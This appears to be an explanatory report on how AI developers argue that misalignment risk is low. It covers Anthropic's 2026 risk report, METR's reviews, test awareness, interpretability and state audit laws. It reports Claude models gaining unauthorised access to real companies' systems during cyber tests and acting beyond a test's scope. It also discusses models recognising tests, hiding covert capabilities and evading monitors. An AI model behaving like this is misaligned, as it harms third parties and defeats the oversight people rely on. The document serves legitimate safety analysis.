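Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains one of the most detailed public arguments of this kind. It covers the company's models as of 15 July, including Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2. One part deals with the risk of misalignment, where a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. Such a model, if it had wide access inside an organisation, could tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering safety research results, and so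 make a later catastrophe more likely.

Anthropic argues through eight claims that this risk is low. Five of them cover three kinds of misalignment:

| Kind of misalignment | How likely or harmful it is | Whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Known from behaviour already seen | Expected harm is low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very unlikely to exist (Claim 3) | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
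| Unknown, severe and limited to certain situations | Expected harm is low (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

Claim 7 is that the company has considered the right threats, and Claim 8 is that the risk of somebody deliberately building in misalignment is low.

Much of this depends on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to deliberately undermine Anthropic's checks without leaving signs that the company would notice. Anthropic supports Claim 3 with evidence from earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of their behaviour. A good part of this evidence comes from searches for severe misalignment that found none. If Claim 1 is false, that evidence loses much of its value all at once, just as all of SMIRK's test results would if its simulator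 were unrealistic.

The wording also makes the argument hard to check, since "somewhat likely" could mean 55% to one reader and 80% to another.

Anthropic lists several defeaters to its own case: covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, dangerous abilities may appear suddenly in larger models, and models may recognise tests more often than it thinks. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. This review might catch reasoning errors, but it is poor evidence for Claim 1, because a model that could mislead its developers could also mislead them in a review.

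### Incidents that weakened the case

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. The company had previously rated it very low, and attributes the change to its greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during tests. Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 test records. It missed the fourth because the search had left out some records, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates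 AI models.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A first scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring about coverage, but the search's detection rate is still uncertain. Finding all four known incidents is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a method that misses about half of all such incidents. The four were also alike, since all came from tests built by one partner, and a different kind of incident might be harder to detect.

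A separate case involved the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 acted beyond the scope of a test in 9 of 43 runs, and these actions affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off.

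AISI reported the incident on 4 August, but Anthropic had not yet examined the records when it published the risk report. Anthropic's own assessment followed on 23 October. The incident is directly relevant to Claim 2, which concerns harm from known misalignment, so a reviewer should treat that claim as provisional between those dates.

### Why METR agreed with the conclusion but not the case

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give METR's judgement in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes to the wording and kept its conclusions.

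METR's best guess was that the July models posed low risk, mainly because it judged them not capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. In the taxonomy's terms, METR accepted the top claim mostly on a capability argument, while much of Anthropic's case concerns how the models behave and what its monitoring would catch.

Jurkovic and colleagues call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They are also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The second criticism seems more serious, because the company needs those methods to detect when limited capability no longer provides protection.

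The internal version contained examples, redacted from the public version, that led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore probably have trusted Claims 5 and 6 too much.

METR had reached a similarly mixed judgement before. METR (2026) reviewed an argument in Anthropic's February report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and the framing of its questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on this evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests.

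METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the August report's section on research that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, the point at which the company's own rules call for more caution.

Agreement about the July models is also weak evidence about their successors, so a capability argument for Claude Mythos 5.2 needs new tests of that model. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be verified, but unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully.

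### When a model recognises a test

Most evidence about alignment comes from putting a model in a situation where it could misbehave and watching what it does. This evidence supports a claim about real use only if the model would act the same way outside the test.

A hypothetical example shows how much a clean audit result can lose its value when models recognise the test. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new model is severely misaligned, and an audit detects 90% of such models with no false alarms. A clean result then lowers the probability to about 0.5%. If recognising the test lets half of the models that would have been detected pass, the audit detects only 45%, and a clean result lowers the probability only to about 2.8%. If all of those models pass, a clean result provides no evidence and the probability stays at 5%.

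Recent models recognise tests often. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, takes the figures below from Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2. They give the share of audit records in which internal measurements linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made:

| Model | Share of audit records |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
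| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The count leaves out records in which a model suspected it was being tested but the measurements did not link that suspicion to a choice, so models may recognise tests more often than the table shows.

The 43% does not measure how much better or worse Mythos 5.2 would have behaved without the suspicion, and cheema criticises Anthropic for offering almost no estimate of this. A model that recognises a test may behave better, but it could also take risks because it thinks nothing real is at stake. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, the models had been told they were in a simulation but were working in real systems.

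Without this estimate, good results are hard to interpret. Suppose an older model breaks out of a deliberately weakened sandbox in 30% of test scenarios and a newer one in 3%. Better training could explain most of this drop, or the newer model may have detected the test more often. Developers could check by giving both models versions of the scenarios that differ only in how realistic they look.

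Another way to look for suspicion is to read a model's written reasoning, but training can make this evidence less reliable. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi comments on the risk report's passage about training that exposed such reasoning to grading. A model trained this way may learn to write what graders like to see, so an innocent-looking explanation becomes weaker evidence of what the model is doing.

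*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, AISI, May 2026), a report that draws on 25 expert interviews, considers monitoring during use and investigation after incidents as well as tests before release. Records of real work are less likely to be distorted by a model's awareness of being tested, because most of the situations are not tests. However, they are a poor guide to how a model behaves when it has a rare opportunity to cause serious harm, which is why developers stage such situations.

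### Evidence from inside the model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a network's internal values, called activations, to find out how the network produces its behaviour. Attribution methods score parts of the input, whereas this research looks for what the network represents and computes between input and output. It appeals to assessors because a model's activations might still show a suspicion that the model keeps out of its writing.

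Anthropic's 43% figure is an example of what this work has added to a pre-release assessment. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each audit record, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal measurements link the model's awareness of the test to a particular choice. The method can therefore count cases where the model never mentions a test.

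The result still depends on the tools, the investigator and the judge. To interpret the 43%, an assessor would need to know how often this process gives a high score to a record in which awareness made no difference. Researchers could estimate this rate by including records from models whose behaviour they already understand.

Intervening on a model gives stronger evidence than measuring it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, Anthropic suppressed some of the internal patterns associated with recognising a test and found that certain kinds of misbehaviour became more common. This supports the claim that test awareness was making the model seem somewhat better behaved than it was. The experiment does not give the exact size of the effect, because suppressing one pattern may disturb others.

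Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field published in November, doubt that current methods are ready to carry a safety argument. Three of the problems they discuss matter particularly to an assessor:

- Researchers often train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect a concept in the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. The probe may also have learned something else, such as the formatting that test prompts share.
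- Sparse autoencoders split activations into thousands of "features", which ideally each stand for one idea. Some features never activate, some duplicate others, and training the autoencoder again from a different random start can produce a different set. Failing to find a feature for deception is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't deceive.
- A partial explanation can create false confidence. Researchers might correctly trace how a model answers one kind of question and wrongly assume that it answers similar questions the same way.

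Barez and colleagues are equally critical of relying on behaviour alone, which they consider unreliable when a model only appears to be aligned. They treat interpretability as one method among many and discuss calls for its claims to be falsifiable and reproducible. Interpretability is currently better at finding problems than at ruling them out. If suppressing an internal pattern makes a model misbehave, developers have learned something important even if they don't fully understand the pattern. However, no published method can search a large model's activations and establish that they contain nothing dangerous.

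### Who can demand or check the argument

No authority issues general-purpose models a certificate comparable to an aircraft type certificate. A type certificate covers a fixed design for a known use, but these models have no single known use and often no fixed design. The EU AI Act places duties on their makers but does not require approval before release.

Most outside review is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. The trust that oversees Anthropic had not requested an outside review of the August report, according to thezvi. Four METR publications about Anthropic from autumn 2026 show that companies agree the terms of outside review case by case. The most extensive of the four is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration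 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

| METR publication | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment review, 20 October | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact it, but did not |
| Assessment of AI research, 5 November | The private risk report and extensive other internal data | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Review of the risk report's research section, 5 November | The same internal data | Could redact non-public information, but METR could describe any redaction that mattered to its conclusions |
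| Mythos 5.2 evaluation, 9 November | The model, a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher | Could review and edit the summary, which METR then signed off |

Giving evaluators more access did not give the public more evidence. In the assessment of AI research, METR could share its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered, but readers have to trust its reading of evidence that it says had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers advance faster. That is a legitimate reason, but the company being assessed still decided which evidence outsiders could examine.

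American states have begun to require parts of this. The dates and duties below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and, for the audits, Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

| Law | In force | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days |
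| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

Illinois is the first state to require such audits. Their value will depend on what the auditors check. Suppose a company's framework promises that staff will review every serious monitoring alarm within a day. An auditor can check 200 alarms against the log and report how many the staff reviewed in time. Checking whether the monitor raises an alarm when a model does something dangerous is much harder, and a company could pass the first check every year with a monitor that misses most dangerous behavior.

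In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks that talk of auditing is premature because companies' safety claims are too vague to prove or disprove, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra, who has worked on a METR investigation, wants outside researchers to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge the evaluators too. An auditor could reply that legal duties give companies a reason to make their claims precise. Cotra and the auditor could both be right if the first audits concentrate on turning vague promises into quantitative claims.

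The Illinois law should also create steadier demand for paid assurance. METR evaluated Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement, so it depended on Anthropic for access but not for a fee. A commercial auditor would depend on its client for both. Few companies are large enough for these laws to cover, so auditors will have few potential clients, and losing one could cost an auditor a large share of its income. Medical device makers also pay the notified bodies that assess them, but a public authority decides which bodies may do the work and can withdraw that right.

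Public evidence would make it easier to notice an auditor who is too friendly to the company. Companies could start by publishing their monitors' measured detection rates for each type of behaviour and the share of internal AI activity that the monitors cover. Some details would have to stay secret so that nobody could exploit gaps in the monitoring, but an auditor with full access could confirm the figures. In Anthropic's case, such figures would have let readers test the claims about monitoring that METR came to doubt after seeing the withheld examples.
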